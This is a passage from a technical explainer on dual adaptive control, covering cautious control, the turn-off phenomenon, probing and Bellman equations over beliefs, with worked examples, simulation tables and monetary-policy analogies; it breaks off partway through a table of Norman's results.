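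In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech he gave as the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Jefferson (2024) finds the same logic in the late 1990s. Alan Greenspan, then chairman, suspected that rising productivity would allow low unemployment without inflation, and persuaded his committee to wait one more meeting. He repeated the advice while inflation fell from above 2 per cent in 1996 to below 2 per cent in the next two years, and the committee raised its interest rate only once. The committee probably learned almost as much by waiting as it would have by raising rates, because evidence about productivity would have arrived either way. A controller facing an unknown gain, by contrast, gets evidence about it only by acting.

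### When uncertainty calls for a stronger action

Blinder's reservation has good grounds, because the argument for doing less assumes that errors in the gain are unrelated to anything else the policymaker is unsure of. Suppose the running plant also has an unknown drift d with mean zero, so that x(next) = x + b·u + d + e, and let C be the covariance between b and d. The expected cost gains a term 2C·u, and the best input becomes

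u = −(b̂·x + C) / (b̂² + P).

If C is positive and x is above its target, a strong drift away from the target tends to come with a high gain, so a large input is most effective when it is most needed. With a standard deviation of 3 for d and a correlation of 0.8 between d and b, C is 2.4 and the best input is −2.32, stronger than the certainty-equivalent input of −2. If C is −0.5 instead, the best input is zero. Ritschel's general form of the cautious rule contains the same kind of term, because engineers often estimate several parameters from the same data and the errors are correlated.

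Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, observed that economists had followed Brainard in attributing any stronger response to covariation of this kind, and found a separate cause, uncertainty about persistence. His fiscal model is x(next) = a·x + b·u + c, where x is the gap, u is the policy, and a is the share of the gap that lasts into the next period. All three coefficients are drawn at random each period. Uncertainty in c leaves the best policy unchanged and uncertainty in b weakens it, but uncertainty in a strengthens it. A large gap next period would multiply the uncertainty in a and make the period after that harder to predict, so it is better to close more of the gap now.

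For example, let b be 1 and the average of a be 1, with equal penalties on the gap and the input and two periods to go. If a is certain, the best first input is −0.6x. If the variance of a is 1, the best first input is about −0.71x. The effect requires some penalty on the input, because without one even a policymaker certain of a would close the whole expected gap at once. Jefferson says uncertainty about how long inflation will last also tends to call for a stronger response, since inflation may otherwise become built into people's expectations.

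In Shupp's second model, a smaller input can also mean a tougher policy. The government fights inflation with wage controls, and the input is how much faster than productivity wages may rise. The model penalizes both inflation and movements in wages relative to prices. For plausible penalties, uncertainty about the effect of wages on prices brings this allowance closer to zero, which makes the controls stricter.

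Near the zero lower bound, a central bank has little room to cut its interest rate further. Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound*, show that uncertainty then calls for looser policy. If the bank keeps rates too low, it can raise them later, but if it raises them too soon, it may not have room to undo the damage. Jefferson gives a similar reason for the Federal Reserve's actions in 2008. The Fed lowered rates in steps from September 2007 and paused the following June because inflation was rising, but when the crisis worsened in September 2008 it quickly cut them to almost zero.

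Jefferson's last case concerns uncertainties to which a policymaker cannot or will not assign probabilities. A policymaker who guards against the worst plausible outcome often responds more strongly than under certainty equivalence. The cautious rule cannot represent this case because it requires a variance P.

These exceptions change the size of the best action without accounting for what the controller will learn from it. A cautious controller can choose the right input for the next step and still perform poorly later, because its small inputs keep it uncertain about the system.

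### Turn-off

Turn-off is the state in which a cautious controller acts so little that it stops learning and stays cautious. Wittenmark introduced the name, which engineers still use, in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971), and Klenske and Hennig also credit earlier work by Aoki in 1967. A large P makes the denominator b̂² + P large, so the input is small. The noise hides the movement that a small input produces, so the measurement hardly lowers P. At the next step P is still large, and the controller again applies a small input.

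If the gain is constant, P cannot rise, so caution only slows learning. If the gain drifts, each random step in the gain adds its variance, q, to P. When a measurement made with a cautious input reduces P by less than q, P grows and the next input is even smaller. The table shows this for q = 0.3, with x held at 1 and b̂ at 0.5 to isolate the effect of the variance. For comparison, it also shows P under certainty-equivalent inputs.

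| Step | Cautious input | P before the step, cautious | P before the step, certainty-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.35 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.27 | 1.60 | 0.46 |
| 10 | −0.20 | 2.22 | 0.46 |

By the tenth step, the cautious controller's expected next cost is about 1.90, compared with 2 for doing nothing. At the start, the certainty-equivalent inputs are far too large for good control, but they keep P low.

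The update formula shows when this happens. One measurement lowers P by P²u²/(σ² + Pu²). Substituting the cautious input for u shows that this reduction is always less than

b̂²·x² / σ².

However large P becomes, the controller cannot reduce it by more than this in one step. In the running example the limit is 0.25, so if q is 0.25 or more, drift makes P grow for as long as x and b̂ stay the same. The limit is low when the estimated gain is small or the plant is close to its target. This agrees with Ritschel's remark that turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small.

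A gain that changes sign gradually passes through zero, and a controller tracking it will have an estimate near zero at about the same time. Åström uses an integrator whose gain b has unknown sign as his main example because no fixed feedback can control it. A rule u = −k·x that stabilizes the plant when b is positive destabilizes it when b is negative. The controller must therefore learn the sign, but the cautious rule makes its smallest inputs when the sign is least certain.

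In practice, noise usually ends turn-off. While the controller does almost nothing, disturbances move the plant away from its target. The cautious input is proportional to x, so it grows with the error. Once |x| is large enough, the input is strong enough for the controller to learn the gain, P falls and the plant returns to its target. With b̂ = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the plant must be about 5.5 units from the target before a measurement can remove more variance than the drift adds. Noise of variance 1 takes about 30 steps on average to carry an idle integrator that far, although the estimate also moves in the meantime and may reach a useful size sooner. Once the plant is back at its target, the inputs are small again, so the cycle can repeat. DTU's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2023), an earlier version of Ritschel's lecture, describes turn-off as dampening the control signal "in periods".

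Turn-off may look the same as good performance. When a plant stays near its target with tiny inputs, the controller's estimate of the gain may be precise or almost completely uncertain. The two cases differ in P, which the estimator computes at every step.

A plant that returns toward its target unaided can stay turned off for longer than an integrator. If it keeps 0.9 of its position at each step, its position without control has a standard deviation of about 2.3. For the same b̂ and q, it would have to be about 6.1 units from the target before a measurement could lower P, and noise alone will rarely push it that far. Turn-off also does less harm in such a plant, because the errors remain limited. A penalty on the input makes turn-off more likely in both kinds of plant, because it adds to the denominator of the cautious rule. In the running example, a penalty of 1 shrinks the input from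 −0.4 to −0.22, and P then falls only to 0.95.

Ritschel concludes that the cautious controller is useful when the parameters are constant or nearly so, and unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, still studied turn-off in a plant with constant parameters, a simplified model of helicopter vibration. What a controller learns about constant parameters does not go out of date, but learning slowly can still hurt performance if the controller has to work well soon.

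Something similar may happen in economic policy, though the cause is good control instead of caution. Jefferson reports that economists have found that inflation responds much less to unemployment than it used to. Some researchers think part of this decline may be an illusion. If a central bank offsets every threat to stable inflation, inflation hardly moves, and the data contain little evidence of how it would respond if the bank did less.

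### Exact turn-off and slow learning

Klenske and Hennig write that as P becomes very large, the input goes to zero and the controller will never learn or act, even when x is large. That is strictly true only in the limit. For any finite P, a controller with a nonzero estimate applies some input whenever x is nonzero, and every input gives some information.

Learning can still be extremely slow. With b̂ = 0.05, P = 1 and x = 1, the cautious input is about −0.05, which lowers P from 1 to 0.9975. About 400 such inputs would provide as much information as one input of size 1. If noise moves the plant to x = 5, the input is five times larger and gives 25 times as much information, so a run of unlucky disturbances can speed up learning considerably. Åström reports that the optimal controller stays close to the cautious one when the control error is large, but acts more strongly than the cautious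 one when the error is moderate and the estimate is poor.

If b̂ is exactly zero, the cautious controller multiplies the plant's position by zero, so its input is zero wherever the plant is. Without an input, b̂ stays at zero and P stays constant or grows with the drift, so no disturbance can make the controller act. The same thing happened to the certainty-equivalent controller whose sensor depended on its input, once its estimate of the position was zero.

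An estimate of the gain that starts away from zero has no chance of landing exactly on zero, since the noise can take any value. But a designer who does not know the gain's sign, and has no reason to favour either one, would naturally start with a belief centred on zero. For the plant in the running example, starting at x = 1 with a constant gain, the cautious controller would then do nothing for the whole run. Over 100 steps its expected total cost would be 5,150, against 100 for a controller that knew the gain.

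One push in either direction is enough to restart learning. With b̂ = 0 and P = 1, an input of size 1 halves the variance and typically moves the estimate about 0.7 away from zero, after which the cautious rule begins to work. According to *Adaptive dual control* (2002), many practical dual controllers add such a push to the cautious rule. The cautious rule never makes this push on its own, because it minimizes only the expected cost of the next step, which the push raises by 1.

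## Probing, and how an optimal controller values information

One push of size 1 would end exact turn-off but add 1 to the expected cost of the next step. Whether it is worth making depends on how much the controller can reduce later costs once it knows the gain better. The controller therefore has to calculate those costs in a way that accounts for what it will have learned by then. Dynamic programming, which Bellman developed for multistage decisions, does this by starting from the last decision, when learning can no longer help, and working backwards.

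### The Bellman equation over beliefs

Let Vₙ(x, b̂, P) be the lowest expected total cost that a controller can achieve over n remaining steps, starting from position x with estimate b̂ and variance P. With one step left, the best input is the cautious one. Putting it into the expected cost gives

V₁(x, b̂, P) = x²·P/(b̂² + P) + σ².

The fraction P/(b̂² + P) is the share of the squared error that the controller cannot remove, on average, because the gain is uncertain. In the running example (x = 1, b̂ = 0.5, P = 1, σ² = 1), this share is 0.8 and V₁ is 1.8.

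With more steps left, the Bellman equation is

Vₙ(x, b̂, P) = min over u of { (x + b̂u)² + Pu² + σ² + E[ Vₙ₋₁(x(next), b̂(next), P(next)) ] }.

The first three terms are the expected cost of the next position, as before. The last term is the expected cost of all the steps after that, assuming that the controller acts as well as it can on whatever it then believes. Computing it requires a forecast of the belief state. Let s² = σ² + Pu² be the variance of the next position, and let w be the surprise in the next measurement, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then

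x(next) = x + b̂u + s·w,

b̂(next) = b̂ + (Pu/s)·w,

P(next) = Pσ²/s².

The same w appears in the first two lines, so the plant and the estimate move together. After an input of −2 in the running example, a surprise of one standard deviation puts the plant at 2.24 and takes the estimate from 0.5 to −0.39. The controller then has a large error to correct, and because the estimate has changed sign, it would now push the opposite way to correct it.

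The input affects the total through both the next position and the controller's belief going into the remaining steps. Deleting the last term gives the cautious rule. That term is zero on the final step because V₀ is zero, so an optimal controller never probes there.

Klenske and Hennig point out that probing can be worthwhile only if at least two steps remain. For the running example, the table gives the expected costs of a two-step run in which the second input is always the best available.

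| First input u | Expected cost, step 1 | Expected cost, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 4.60 |
| −0.4 (cautious) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 4.38 |
| −0.67 (best) | 1.89 | 2.39 | 4.28 |
| −2 (certainty-equivalent) | 5.00 | 1.97 | 6.97 |

The best first input is about two-thirds larger than the cautious one, and the difference is probing. Probing lowers the total cost by only about 2 per cent, partly because the controller already learns something from the cautious input. It matters far more when a passive controller would learn nothing.

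### A gain that may be +1 or −1

Suppose the gain b is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the plant is at x = 10 with noise of variance 1 and two steps to go. If the sign were known, the controller would bring the plant to its target in the first step, and the expected total cost would be 2.

The average gain is zero, so the cautious rule gives an input of 0. The plain certainty-equivalent rule is undefined because it divides by zero, but averaging the two ideal inputs, −10 and +10, also gives 0. Planning both inputs on the assumption that no more measurements will arrive gives 0 as well. An input of zero gives no information about the gain, so each controller applies zero again at the second step. The expected costs of the two steps are 100 + 1 and 100 + 2, for a total of 203.

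Now let the controller apply some input u and observe the change in position, y = b·u + e. If b is +1, y is centred on u, and if b is −1, on −u. Bayes' rule gives odds of exp(2uy/σ²) in favour of +1, and the new average of b is

m = tanh(uy/σ²).

This m runs from −1, when the controller is certain that the gain is negative, to +1, when it is certain that the gain is positive. Because b² is always 1, the expected square of the final position after a second input v is x² + 2m·x·v + v² + σ², where x is now the position after the first step. The best choice is v = −m·x, and the expected cost of the second step is

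x²(1 − m²) + σ².

With a first input of 2, the plant will usually move by about 2 in one direction or the other. If it moves by 1.5, to 11.5, then m is about 0.995, the controller applies an input of about −11.4, and the expected cost is 2.3. If it moves by only 0.2, which is unlikely, the evidence is weak, m is 0.38, and the expected cost is about 90. There is also a 2 per cent chance that the noise exceeds the effect of the input and makes the wrong sign look more likely.

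Averaging over all possible movements gives the expected total for each first input.

| First input u | Expected cost, step 1 | Expected cost, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 102 | 203 |
| 1 | 102 | 46.2 | 148.2 |
| 2 | 105 | 7.9 | 112.9 |
| 2.5 | 107.3 | 2.9 | 110.2 |
| 3 | 110 | 1.4 | 111.4 |
| 10 | 201 | 1 | 202 |

An input of 2 adds 4 to the first-step cost and cuts the second-step cost by about 94. The best probe is close to 2.5. A larger input mostly adds to the first-step cost, because 2.5 is already enough to identify the sign almost with certainty. The last row shows a controller that guesses the sign and applies the full correction. Half the time the plant lands near 20 instead of near 0, and the total cost is about the same as doing nothing, even though the first step reveals the sign with certainty.

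Each opposite probe (−2, −2.5 and so on) has the same expected cost as its positive counterpart, because a push in either direction reveals the sign equally well. The expected cost therefore has two lowest points, one on each side of zero. Klenske and Hennig found the same shape for a normally distributed gain when they computed the two-step cost of a similar plant by random sampling.

A probe's value also depends on how useful the information will be. If the plant starts at its target instead of at 10, the best first input is about 0.5, and it lowers the expected total only from 3 to about 2.9. Disturbing a plant that is already on target still helps slightly because noise will move it off target anyway, and the controller can then use what it learned about which way to push.

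### More steps, more reason to probe

With one step left, the probe of 2.5 has no later decision to improve, so it only raises the expected cost from 101 to about 107. With more steps left, the probe adds the same expected cost, but the controller can reuse what it learned in later decisions.

| Steps in the run | Input always 0 | Probe of 2.5, then the cautious rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 107 | −6 |
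| 2 | 203 | 110 | 93 |
| 3 | 306 | 111 | 195 |
| 10 | 1,055 | 118 | 937 |

Each extra step adds more than 100 to the cost of the controller that does nothing, but only slightly more than 1 to the cost of the one that probed. The best probe size hardly changes with the number of steps, because the correction at the second step is usually large enough to remove any remaining doubt about the sign of the gain. The saving from probing would grow more slowly if the gain drifted, since the controller would have to keep relearning it, or if later costs were discounted.

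In the running example, a longer run also calls for a larger first input, because the controller has to learn the size of the gain as well as its sign, and extra precision remains useful. The best first input is −0.4 in a run of one step and −0.67 in a run of two. For long runs it is about −1.5, according to a formula that Åström published.

### The integrator with unknown gain

The formula rests on Åström's work with Helmersson, in which they solved the Bellman equation numerically for this plant. The belief state has three numbers, but Åström explains that the cost depends on only two quantities, the position in standard deviations of the noise (x/σ) and the estimate in its own standard deviations (b̂/√P). This made the task easier, because a computer can tabulate a function of two numbers on a grid.

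With σ² = P = 1, and for positive x and b̂, the formula for long runs is

u = −[ (0.56 + b̂)/(2.2 + 0.08b̂ + b̂²) · x + 1.9/(1.7 + b̂⁴) ].

For other values of σ and P, it holds with x/σ in place of x, b̂/√P in place of b̂ and u√P/σ in place of u. Changing the sign of either x or b̂ changes the sign of the input.

The part that multiplies x resembles the cautious rule, with somewhat different numbers. The other part is a push that does not depend on x. It is about 1.1 when the estimate is poor and shrinks quickly as the estimate improves. When b̂ is five times its standard deviation, the push is about 0.003, and the formula almost matches both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent rules. The table compares the three for b̂ = 0.5.

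| Position x | Cautious | Certainty-equivalent | Optimal for long runs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −1 | −1.3 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 10 | −4 | −20 | −5.3 |

Far from the target, the optimal input is fairly close to the cautious one, because a push of 4 already gives plenty of information and a much larger one could do serious harm if the sign is wrong. Near the target, the controller learns little from the weak cautious push, so the optimal input is stronger than even the certainty-equivalent one.

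The fixed push also prevents turn-off. As b̂ approaches zero, the cautious input goes to zero, but the formula still gives an input of about −(0.25x + 1.1). Even with x near zero, a push of that size cuts the variance by more than half. If the estimate then crosses zero, the push reverses direction, so the control law is discontinuous at b̂ = 0.

Åström also simulated a dual controller for 4,000 steps on an integrator whose gain varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through. He reports that the controller had little difficulty. It began probing well before the sign changed, and jumped between caution and probing as the gain went through zero. In a master's thesis from the same department, *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1998), Cervin found that even an approximate dual controller performed much better than the cautious and certainty-equivalent controllers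 when the gain varied.

### Why exact solutions are rare

In principle, the same method works for any plant. Åström describes the resulting controller as two parts, an estimator that updates the belief state and a fixed function that turns each belief state into an input. The designer can compute that function before the plant runs, but the size of the computation makes this difficult.

A plant with three measured states and six unknown parameters is modest by engineering standards, but its belief state takes 30 numbers. These are the three states, the six parameter estimates, and the six variances and fifteen covariances that describe the uncertainty of the estimates. The covariances are needed because an error in one estimate usually goes with an error in another. A grid with only ten values for each number would have 10³⁰ points, and a computer that processed a billion points a second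 would need about 30 trillion years to go through it once. At every point it would also have to search over inputs and, for each input, average over the possible measurements. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Strategy for Dual Adaptive Control* says conventional methods fail because they need to sample the complete space of belief states.

The equation can't be solved algebraically to avoid using the grid. V₁ has b̂² in its denominator, and one step earlier the next estimate is still random, so V₂ requires averaging a fraction with a random denominator. Klenske and Hennig note that this average has no closed form and that the expressions become more complicated as the run gets longer. They could find the best input for two steps by sampling, but knew of no successful solution of that kind for longer runs with continuous states. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson removed the position, leaving only m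 and P in the belief state, but the equation still had no closed-form solution in general.

The count of 30 also assumes exact measurements. With noisy sensors, the controller is unsure of the state as well as the parameters. If an unknown parameter also multiplies the state, the controller's belief is no longer a normal distribution, and no fixed list of means and variances fully describes it.

A few problems are small or special enough to escape these difficulties. Sternby (1976), in *A simple dual control problem with an analytical solution*, replaced the continuous plant with one that has only four states. The input changes the probabilities of moving between states, so averaging over the next state takes a sum of at most four terms instead of an integral over every possible position. Sternby derived the optimal dual law analytically and compared its performance with that of several simpler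 laws. Such a problem is a useful test case because one can calculate exactly how much worse each simpler law performs than the optimal one.

Another approach is to change what counts as optimal. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) replaces probabilities with an opponent who chooses the disturbances and the unknown, constant parameters to do the most damage. The goal is a control law that limits how strongly disturbances can affect the state, whatever the opponent chooses. The paper solves the Bellman equation for this problem exactly, which proves and extends a conjecture that Vinnicombe had stated for plants with one state. The optimal law still tends to learn the parameters early to exploit them later, so the incentive to learn does not require a probability distribution for the gain.

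### Runs with no last step

Many plants run indefinitely, so there is no final step from which to work backwards. The usual remedy is to multiply each step's cost by a factor α, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, which keeps the total finite. The optimal cost V from any belief then equals the lowest achievable sum of the immediate cost and α times the expected V at the next belief. V appears on both sides of this equation, and it is not obvious that a solution exists, is unique, or can be computed.

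Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, answer these questions for a close relative of the problem without a position, in which the input u produces a measurement b·u + e and the belief is m and P. Their version also allows several inputs and several unknown parameters. Kiefer and Nyarko earlier proved similar results, but only for inputs within a limited range and costs with a fixed upper bound, which squared costs don't have.

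The proof uses the identity behind the earlier column of equal numbers. Whatever the input, a measurement does not change the expected value of m² + P, the mean square of the unknown gain. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson measure the allowed growth of costs against 1 + m² + P.

Suppose two guesses at V differ by no more than c·(1 + m² + P) at every belief, for some constant c. By the identity, the expected difference after one more step with any input is also at most c·(1 + m² + P), and the factor α then shrinks it. Choosing the best input for each guess cannot widen the gap again. Each round of the calculation therefore multiplies the bound on the gap by α, so ten rounds with α = 0.5 shrink it about a thousandfold.

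It follows that the optimal cost is the equation's only nonnegative solution that grows no faster than the yardstick. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson also prove that some optimal rule depends only on the current belief, not on the time. An iterative computation can start from any allowed guess and converge to the optimal cost, even with an error in every round, as long as the errors shrink to zero. The results need mild conditions, for example that the immediate cost grows no faster than the yardstick.

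These theorems do not apply to the original problem with normally distributed noise. Continuous noise raises technical questions about whether the averages and minima in the equation are well defined. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson avoid these questions by replacing the surprise w with a variable that takes only countably many values, still with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest choice is a coin toss between −1 and +1. The identity still holds because it depends only on the mean and variance. With m = 0.5, P = 1, σ² = 1 and u = −2, the coin toss moves the estimate to either 1.39 or −0.39. The average of m² is 1.05, P falls to 0.2, and the sum is 1.25, as it is with normal noise.

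Other quantities do change. On the last step, the cautious rule leaves a share P/(m² + P) of the error. This share averages about 0.33 after the coin toss and about 0.39 with normal noise, which can put the estimate much closer to zero. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson leave open how far the optimal costs and rules of the two models differ. Their model also has no position, so the theorems do not cover the integrator.

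The coin toss, with α = 0.5 and an immediate cost of (u − m)² + m² + 2P, illustrates the theory. The input u = m minimizes this cost. The optimal rule, computed on a grid of 9,801 beliefs with 401 inputs tried at each, differs noticeably from u = m only where m is small and P is large. There, u = m gives little information and the controller has much to learn, so the optimal input is larger. Elsewhere the optimal rule stays within 0.1 of u = m.

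A two-step version of the same problem can be solved by hand. At the second step the best input is m, and the identity fixes the expected value of m² + P, so the first input can reduce future cost only by lowering the remaining P. If m is 0, the controller weighs a present cost of u² against a future cost of ½·P/(1 + Pu²). For P below about 1.41, the best first input is exactly zero. Above that value, probing is better, and at P = 3 the best first input is about 0.6 or −0.6.

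## Caution against probing in a simulated comparison

Caution and probing push the first input in opposite directions, and which effect is stronger depends on the problem's parameter values. Bar-Shalom and Tse tested this by simulating one small plant with seven sets of parameter values and comparing the first inputs of several controllers with the optimal first input. One of the controllers was their own, which splits the expected cost into parts to show how much of it favors caution and how much favors probing.

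### Splitting the expected cost into three parts

Bar-Shalom and Tse approximate the last term of the Bellman equation, the expected cost of the remaining steps, for one candidate input at a time. A computer predicts the next state under that input as if the estimates were right and there were no noise. From that state, it computes the certainty-equivalent inputs for the remaining steps and the path the plant would follow under them, which Bar-Shalom and Tse call the nominal path.

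The real plant will leave this path because of noise and errors in the estimates. The method therefore expands the remaining cost around the nominal path to second order, keeping the deviations, their squares and their products and dropping terms of higher order. Finding the best corrections to the nominal inputs is then much like solving the LQG problem, and a formula gives their expected cost. The corrections may use estimates from later measurements, so the approximation still accounts for learning.

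The result is a sum of three parts. The deterministic part is the cost along the nominal path. The caution part comes from the uncertainty already present when the input takes effect, and from later noise. The input cannot remove this uncertainty but does change how much it adds to the cost. The probing part comes from the uncertainty that will remain after each future measurement, which the input can reduce by making the measurements more informative. The computer searches for the input with the lowest sum, the controller applies it, and the calculation repeats after the next measurement.

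In a two-step run of the running example (x = 1, b̂ = 0.5, P = 1, σ² = 1), a first input u puts the nominal path at 1 + 0.5u. The nominal second input, −(1 + 0.5u)/0.5, then takes it to the target. The three parts are

deterministic: (1 + 0.5u)²

caution: u² + 2

probing: [(1 + 0.5u)/0.5]² / (1 + u²).

The u² in the caution part is the term P·u², which makes a cautious controller push less. The 2 is the noise from the two steps. In the probing part, 1/(1 + u²) is the variance left after the first measurement. It multiplies the square of the nominal second input because any remaining error in the gain multiplies that input.

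| First input u | Deterministic | Caution | Probing | Sum | Exact expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.60 |
| −0.4 | 0.64 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 5.01 | 4.38 |
| −0.67 | 0.44 | 2.45 | 1.22 | 4.11 | 4.28 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 4.45 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 6.97 |

The sum is lowest at an input of −1, but the best input is −0.67, so the method probes too hard here. Its choice has a slightly higher cost than the cautious input of −0.4, which ignores the second step. The error comes from the nominal path, which assumes a full certainty-equivalent push at the second step. With no first input, the approximation assigns a cost of 4 to the uncertain gain. A controller could avoid that cost by doing nothing at the second step, which would leave the plant one unit from its target at a cost of 1.

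### The seven cases

The simulated plant is x(next) = a·x + b·u + c + e, where a and the constant push c are known, the gain b is unknown, and e is noise. The position x starts at zero, and c pushes it away at every step. The cost is half the weighted sum of the squared positions and squared inputs over two steps. In Case I, a is 0.7, c is 3.5, the estimate of b is −0.5 with variance 0.5, the noise variance is 0.2, and all the weights are 1. Case II cuts the weight on the input to 0.2, and the later cases keep that weight. Case III also raises the noise variance to 1, and Case IV is Case II with an estimated gain of zero. Cases V to VII have a weaker push of 1. In Case VII only the final position counts.

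For each first input, Bar-Shalom and Tse ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a true gain from the controller's initial belief, applied the input, updated the belief and then applied the cautious rule, which is optimal on the last step. They used the same random draws for every controller, and found the optimal first input by searching for the lowest simulated cost. Because the second input always followed the optimal rule, the comparison tests only the first input, and so understates the harm of using certainty equivalence at both steps.

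The table gives the average cost, with the first input in brackets. The "cautious passive" method is the open-loop-optimal feedback controller, which accounts for its current uncertainty but plans as though no more measurements will arrive.

| Case | Certainty equivalence | Cautious passive | Three-part method | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.16 (2.53) | 17.24 (1.71) | 17.35 (1.33) | 17.23 (1.63) |
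| II | 17.18 (5.30) | 12.53 (2.69) | 12.65 (2.00) | 12.50 (2.46) |
| III | 18.47 (5.30) | 14.55 (2.69) | 15.07 (2.04) | 14.54 (2.85) |
| IV | 24.10 (0) | 24.10 (0) | 18.70 (2.40) | 17.60 (1.67) |
| V | 2.11 (1.51) | 1.89 (0.77) | 1.93 (0.58) | 1.88 (0.89) |
| VI | 1.56 (1.25) | 1.41 (0.62) | 1.42 (0.55) | 1.41 (0.70) |
| VII | 0.656 (0.34) | 0.633 (0.49) | 0.681 (0.08) | 0.605 (0.85) |

In Case I the caution part rises with the first input, while the probing part falls more slowly. Raising the input from 1.33 to 2.53 lowers the deterministic part by about 1.0 and the probing part by about 0.3, but raises the caution part by about 3.0. The method therefore selects 1.33, well below the certainty-equivalent input. Its average cost is within 1 per cent of the optimum, compared with about 5 per cent above the optimum for certainty equivalence.

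Case IV is the one in which learning has to be deliberate. Because the estimated gain is zero, certainty equivalence and the cautious passive method both apply no control at either step. MacRae's and Chow's methods were supposed to take learning into account, but they also chose zero and had the same cost, 24.10. The three-part method applied a larger control than it should have, but it still reduced the cost by 5.40, compared with 6.50 for the optimal controller.

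### What the simulations support

Bar-Shalom and Tse's conclusion that caution dominates probing in every case except IV holds for their own method but not for the optimal controller. Their method's first input is below the certainty-equivalent one in the other six cases, while the optimal controller's is below it in only five of them. In Case VII the optimal first input is 0.85, two and a half times the certainty-equivalent 0.34. A large first input incurs little penalty there because the first position is not penalized, and the better estimate it gives helps control the only position that is.

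The three-part method missed this, chose 0.08 and tied for last with MacRae's. Its expansion is probably the cause. If m is where the plant would go without a second input, the ideal second input is −b·m/(0.2 + b²), which is largest in size when b is about ±0.45. Near the estimate of −0.5, a small error in b hardly changes this input, so an expansion in small errors gives almost no value to a better estimate. But the standard deviation of b is 0.71, and errors of that size change the ideal input a great deal, sometimes reversing its sign.

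Leaving out the optimum, the table agrees with their ranking of certainty equivalence as second best in the last case and worst in the others. In Case IV certainty equivalence ties for last place with three other methods, and in Case VII its lead over Chow's method (0.656 against 0.659) is smaller than the standard error of about 0.004.

The cautious passive method did better than the three-part method in every case but IV. It came within half a per cent of the optimum in five cases, but was about 5 per cent above it in Case VII and 37 per cent above it in Case IV. Bar-Shalom and Tse give two reasons for its success: it learned by accident, and the runs were short. In Case I its push of 1.71, made only to counter the constant push c, cut the variance of the gain from 0.5 to 0.06. After that there was little left to learn and only one decision in which to use any new knowledge. They did not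 name a winner, and wrote that longer runs would be needed to show properly how caution and probing compete.

### Longer runs with a distant target

Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, had already run a longer test of the same kind of method, on a plant with three states and six unknown parameters over 20 steps. This problem is far too large to solve with the Bellman equation, but one run of the approximate method took 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 computer, compared with 6 seconds for certainty equivalence. In the first example, one state had to reach 20 at the end, and nothing before then mattered except a small penalty on the inputs. In the second, all three states had to reach set values.

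| Average over 20 runs | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Dual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, one state to reach its target | 6 | 114 | 14 |
| Cost, all three states to reach their targets | 15 | 104 | 28 |

In the first example, certainty equivalence typically missed the target by about 15 units out of 20, and the dual method by about 5. Before the final step, the dual method used more than twice as much input as certainty equivalence.

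Certainty equivalence did better on the second example than on the first, though the second was harder. Tse explains that steering all three states took several steps of strong input, so the controller had to start earlier and learned the parameters as a side effect. In the first example it could wait until almost the last step, when it still had poor estimates of how the plant would respond.

The gap comes from only 20 runs, all on the same true plant. Four of that plant's six parameters lay two or more standard deviations from the controllers' starting estimates. A controller that treats its estimates as correct will do especially poorly on such a plant.

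Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, a report that reprints several of his papers, returned to this guidance problem with the three-part split. In the 1981 paper, he found that the probing part made up about 80 per cent of the expected cost at the first step. He noted that this was close to the improvement of about 85 per cent over certainty equivalence in the simulations. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from the same 20 runs, so it is not a second test.

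Bar-Shalom used the split to sort problems into three classes. Where the deterministic part dominates, certainty equivalence is good enough. Where the caution part dominates, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty in the time it has. Active learning can help much only where the probing part dominates. Bar-Shalom was responding to W. M. Wonham, who had remarked about ten years earlier that allowing for randomness brings only marginal gains unless the disturbances are very large, in which case the system is useless anyway. His counterexample was the guidance problem, where the uncertainty was large at the start but the controller could remove most of it.

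In a 1980 paper, Wenk and Bar-Shalom tested another dual method with more runs. The plant was one of two known candidates, equally likely at the start. In one, an input had an effect of 2 immediately and 0.45 a step later. In the other, the effects were 1 and 0.9. Each run lasted five steps, with a heavy penalty for missing the final target, which was well above the earlier ones. Over 200 runs, the dual method's average cost was 33 per cent lower than that of certainty equivalence, and 31 per cent lower than that of a passive method that averages the ideal inputs for the two candidates according to their probabilities. With different weights, the average costs were 264 for certainty equivalence, 221 for the averaging method and about 110 for the dual method. Wenk and Bar-Shalom expect active learning to be worthwhile when the final state carries a heavy penalty and the run is too short for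 passive learning to be enough.

### When probing loses

Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, varied the final target directly. He wanted an active method that needed little enough computation for large economic models, and tested it on a plant with one state and three unknown coefficients. Each run had ten steps, with a target of zero for the first nine and a different target for the last. The controller began each run with only five observations from which to estimate the coefficients. The table gives average costs over 100 runs, for a plant whose true gain was 0.1. The cautious passive method here is closely related to the one in the seven cases.

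| Final target | Coefficients known | Certainty equivalence | Cautious passive | Norman's dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.36 | 9.67 | 10.49 |
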